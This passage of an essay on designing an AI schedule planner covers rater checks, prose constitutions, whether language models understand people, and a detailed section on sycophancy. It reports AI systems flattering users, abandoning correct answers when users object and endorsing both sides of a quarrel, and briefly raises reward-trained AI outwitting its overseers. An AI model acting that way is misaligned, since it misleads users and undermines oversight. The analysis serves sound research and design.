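A company can check its raters and its instructions on a few hundred comparisons before it pays for a hundred thousand. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. **Separate facts from values.** Raters can check whether a timetable contains a clash. Whether a free evening is worth two unfinished errands is a question for the user. The company should also write down which biases it intends to correct, and ask some users whether they agree that these are mistakes.

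2. **Include questions with known answers.** *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies this way of checking raters. Some of the wrong answers should look better than the right ones, for example by being longer or more confident, because easy questions only catch raters who aren't paying attention.

3. **Repeat some comparisons a few days later, with the two answers in the opposite order.** If a rater picks the better answer 90% of the time and errs at random, she will agree with herself 82% of the time. At 70%, she will agree with herself only 58% of the time. Someone who always makes the same mistake agrees with herself every time, so this test can't replace the known answers.

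4. **Give the same comparisons to several raters and measure how far they agree.** *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that researchers rarely calculate a standard measure of such agreement for preference data. It also found that people agreed more on pairs between which AI raters saw a clear difference, so a cheap AI check can show where to hire more people. If raters disagree because they want different things, the company should record both preferences instead of averaging them.

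5. **Test every aid against no aid.** The company should assign raters at random, run both groups at the same time, and look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong. It should repeat the test once the raters have had practice.

6. **Train a small reward model and look beyond its accuracy.** The company can reverse 10% of the labels on purpose, train again, and see how many pairs change order. If few do, errors of that size are tolerable as long as they are random. It should also check whether longer answers score higher regardless of quality. Finally, it should have the reward model pick the best of many new answers and compare the picks with something other than the raters' approval, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for approval signals in general. For a planner, that could be whether users kept to the timetable and were still glad of it a week later.

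## Relying on what a language model has already learned about people

The language model inside Ruth's planner had learned a lot about people before any rater compared two timetables. Its training text contained advice on managing overfull diaries, apologies to neglected sisters and complaints about gyms. A designer might therefore hope to skip most of the psychology and tell the planner in English to behave like a considerate assistant.

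### Why plain instructions might be enough

People who delegate often rely on what the other person already knows. A manager who says "keep my evenings reasonably free" doesn't explain why people get tired, because the secretary already understands why someone would want free evenings. A language model can fill in much of the same background. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the persuasion experiments suggest that such models have also learned what persuades people.

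Words also carry information that formulas lose. "Considerate" is a thick concept, and many sentences show how people apply it. A designer who writes a reward function instead has to pick a discount rate, a β and a list of things Ruth might want, and may get any of them wrong. If the planner misreads an instruction, Ruth can correct it with another sentence.

Human writing seems to offer a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because people often write down their normative assumptions, for example "I only said yes because I was exhausted". A system that learns to predict such sentences also learns how people usually tell wants from mistakes. The designer then doesn't have to spell out these assumptions, but she still has to assume that people's usual way of telling wants from mistakes is right, and hope that the model has learned it correctly and will act on it.

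### A constitution in prose

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the best-developed example of this approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes at length the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It uses words like "wisdom" and "virtue" because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. The online copy still gave this explanation in late November 2026.

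Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The company now thinks that a model must be given the reasons behind a principle to apply it in new situations. Askell and colleagues keep firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be very serious or where people would try to exploit any flexibility. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, partly because they worry that training a model on a rule could affect more than the behavior the rule covers. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to.

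To help someone well, Claude should attend to five things, which would look roughly like this in Ruth's case:

| What to attend to | Ruth's week |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | A slot for each of the twelve items |
| Final goals | A week that she can actually get through |
| Unstated standards | No calls during lunch, though she never said so |
| Autonomy | She may keep a foolish 7 a.m. meeting after hearing the objection |
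| Wellbeing | She hasn't had a free evening for a month |

Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. To avoid both flattery and paternalism, Claude should draw on what Askell and colleagues call "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone.

This takes a good deal of psychology for granted. It assumes that people have goals behind their requests, that they can enjoy things that harm them, and that what they would say on reflection deserves more weight than what they want now. The last assumption is normative, and Irving and Askell had already made it about raters. It doesn't determine what the planner should do if Ruth reflects on Sunday and decides to go to the gym, then reflects on Friday and decides that rest matters more. Askell and colleagues also assume that narrow training changes the machine's general picture of itself. They admit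 that parts of their thinking may later look badly wrong, and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document.

So a designer who writes a constitution still uses an everyday theory of people, stated in ordinary words, and the language model has to supply the detail.

### Knowing and caring

Richard Loosemore made an early version of the argument for plain instructions. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell making people happy from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. Rob Bensinger answered him in 2013.

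Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil her values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie was powerful and understood her perfectly, and nobody had made it hate her, but it had a different goal. Intelligence guarantees that the machine can learn her values, but not that its goal is to fulfil them.

Bensinger argued that making "do what I mean" the goal wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI would understand the phrase only after its goals had been set. He expected programmers to write the goals of a simple early system, which would then improve itself until it was far more intelligent than they were. The programmers would have to translate "do what I mean" into signs that they knew how to specify, and any mistake in those signs would survive in later versions. The finished machine could work out what its makers had intended, but it would have no motive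 to correct a goal that it didn't regard as faulty.

Language models reverse this order. They learn what "considerate" means from text before developers train their conduct, so developers can use the word in that training. This removes much of the difficulty that Bensinger saw in getting meaning into a machine. Developers can also retrain a model that behaves badly, at least while it doesn't resist. But training still strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, which may differ from what the instructions describe, so Bensinger's main point still holds.

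As Carlsmith noted, current chatbots follow instructions well even in unfamiliar situations, and a system indifferent to what people mean would not obviously do so. But a reader of Bensinger's essay had already pointed out that training an AI with a reward button may seem to work until the AI can outwit the person who presses it. If so, good behaviour in a weak system is a poor guide to how a stronger one would behave.

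However, models do not always use what they have learned. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test with medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. The same paper cites work that traced such switches to the late layers of the network, where agreement with the user overrides facts that the model has learned. If that is right, the model still has the knowledge but something else determines its answer, and it is not just treating the objection as evidence, as a modest person might. This can happen even if the model has no secret aims of its own.

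### Do the models know how people choose?

Plain instructions can also fail because the model is wrong about people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks from psychology.

One task was to predict choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or an even chance of $12. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, so the uncertain option is worth $6. The classic rational choice is to take it, but many people prefer the certain $5. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. They compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with the option of higher expected value. In this table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none:

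| Source of the choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what people would do, its predictions were much closer to the rational rule than to what people did. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to the human data. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models matched neither people nor the rule very well. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, seems to have ignored the probabilities completely in some of these answers.

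The answer format exaggerates the gap between 0.48 and 0.94. The models gave all-or-nothing answers, like the rule itself, whereas the human data are shares of choices. Even if a majority of people always took the better gamble, the correlation would stay below 1 if the size of that majority varied, say from 55% to 95%. But when Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the share of people who would take each gamble, the results were similar, with only slightly lower correlations.

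The other task was to infer what someone likes from what she takes. If she takes a red sweet when she could have had two others, that is stronger evidence that she likes red sweets than if she had no alternative. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strongly they suggested a preference, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87. In the sweets version, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with the predictions of a rational theory.

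People expect others to act more rationally than they do, and language models make the same error. Raters who check a planner's reasoning may therefore miss this error. The planner may conclude from three missed gym sessions that Ruth dislikes the gym, and a rater who would have concluded the same may approve.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from the text that models train on. They propose separate models for matching what people expect and what people do. Ruth's planner could then explain a timetable the way she would expect, but use a model of actual behaviour to estimate whether she will go to the gym on Friday.

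All the models in these tests are from 2024 or earlier, and later studies don't show one consistent error. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted people's choices between lotteries from their age, gender, education and income. Both predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini came closer. Predicting too much caution is a different mistake from following expected value, which favours neither caution nor risk.

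Other researchers have looked at the gambles that models choose for themselves. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o followed expected value almost exactly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that Gemini was more cautious than people, while Claude and DeepSeek sought risk. According to Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of what it predicts about others, and none of these studies repeats Liu and colleagues' prediction task. Still, the differences among models suggest that no single correction will fix them all, so a designer has to test the one she uses.

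### A model trained on psychology experiments

If edited text makes people look too rational, a designer can train a model on what people do in experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present such a model as a foundation model of human cognition. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions from 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and gambling. They wrote out each participant's whole session as text, so the model could use the participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones.

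Centaur predicts people's behavior well on a set of tests that its developers call the "cognitive decathlon". They report that training also brought its internal activity closer to human brain activity, and they consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accept the predictions but reject that conclusion. Centaur was trained to match human answers, so it is unsurprising that it does. Many different mechanisms could produce the same answers, just as aeroplanes and birds fly in different ways. The similarity to brain activity may arise because the person and the model are dealing with the same task. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a matching mechanism from matching behaviour the *ascription fallacy*.

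Da Pelo and colleagues concentrate on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may be rewarded. Psychologists use the task to distinguish people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Da Pelo and colleagues described the task to other language models but did not train them on it. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's special training also showed high similarity to brain activity.

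This result weakens the claim that Centaur's performance reveals how people think. Training on experiments may still be useful, because a result on one task is little evidence about the rest of the 160 experiments. The result is partly good news for the designer of a planner, since an ordinary model with a good description of the situation may predict people nearly as well as a specially trained one.

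The mechanism also matters less to a designer than to a psychologist. If Centaur could forecast that Ruth will accept any timetable at 11 p.m., the planner should wait until morning, however Centaur made the forecast. The mechanism becomes important in situations unlike the training data. A model that has learned how people press buttons for small rewards may be a poor guide to whether Ruth will regret moving abroad, and a model that worked as people do would probably predict this better.

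Even perfect predictions would leave the question of values open. Psych-101 records which gamble a participant took, but not whether she would have been better off with the other.

### What people like to hear

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them too much. It is the best-documented case of a model misusing what it has learned about people.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published within days, explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on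 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical example can illustrate how such a shift can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on clicks.

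| Weight of main signal and clicks | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training switches from favouring the frank reply to favouring the flattering one once clicks count for more than a third of the total. This can happen even if the model misunderstands nothing.

OpenAI already had a written description of good conduct, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The new reward signal also measured whether users liked the replies, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block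 a launch even when the metrics look good.

Measuring sycophancy is harder than it sounds. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects results from earlier studies:

| What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies that match the user's views, such as political ones | Over 90% for some models |
| Switching from an initial answer to the user's | 58.2% |
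| Agreeing with a false claim by the user | 63.7% on average |
| Approving of what the user did | 49–51% more often than people do |

These figures measure different things, so the highest one doesn't identify the worst problem. The last figure is also relative, so if people approve of 40 actions out of 100, a model that approves 50% more often approves of 60. A switch to the user's answer may be an improvement, and only about a quarter of the switches in the second row went from a correct answer to a wrong one. The clearest sign of a problem is when a model is given the same quarrel from each side and its answers support both people, because at least one of those answers must be wrong.

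*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal disputes with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In studies reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people nevertheless rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were keener to use them again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates several kinds of flattery and finds that an excited tone increases trust and liking, while other kinds have less favourable effects.

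Reports disagree about whether newer models are less sycophantic. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic replies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. But Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models in which three, including sycophancy, had grown worse. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

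Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. In a test that the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT reported in November 2026, researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 messages in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. The chatbots objected nine times out of ten, but some approved of behaviour in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old, and each conversation was one question and one answer, so the test doesn't rank current products or show what happens over weeks. The newest Gemini model still misses the target that Google sets in its own sycophancy tests. Developers can probably train away approval of obvious wrongdoing more easily, because raters recognise it. Ruth's request for a fifth full evening looks harmless, so such a test may never catch a planner that calls it a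 great idea.

### What is left for the designer

A designer who relies on a language model still has to choose what the training rewards and what the tests measure, even though she doesn't have to write a theory of tiredness into the model. To make those choices, she needs to know when people's approval is a bad guide to what is good for them.

Suppose the company tries two versions of the planner and asks users for their opinion twice:

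| Version | Approve of the timetable on sight | Are glad of it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

A company that only counts clicks will release version A. To notice the difference, it has to collect the later answers, but these come slowly, and people who have stopped using the planner won't give them. Treating those answers as the better measure is a normative assumption, which the company should state. A persuasive planner could also influence the answers by telling Ruth what a productive week she had, so a few facts that its words can't change are worth recording, such as whether the dinner with her sister took place.

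The designer can also construct tests in which pleasing the user conflicts with helping her. Ruth might proudly submit a timetable that contains a clash, or mistakenly insist that the dentist opens on Sundays. She and Tom might each describe the same quarrel over the meeting room, and the planner would fail if it sided with both. The score should not depend on anyone's approval. The tests should continue over many conversations, since the planner remembers what has pleased Ruth before.

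To test the planner's assumptions about people, the designer needs data on choices where psychologists know how people err, such as choices between gambles or between a small reward now and a larger one later. The planner predicts what share of people took each option, and the designer compares its predictions with the real shares and with the rational choice. The designer should use unpublished results where possible, because the model may have been trained on the published ones. If the planner consistently predicts that people choose more rationally than they did, it will probably infer too much intention from what Ruth does. The company can then tune the model on real decisions, or have the planner ask Ruth whenever its conclusion depends on her having chosen well.

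The company should correct the planner's reward before it improves the planner's model of Ruth. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender whose goal was to get people's attention did more harm when it had information about their weaknesses than when it had to guess. A planner whose training rewards Ruth's approval would likewise use a better model of her mistakes to get more approval.
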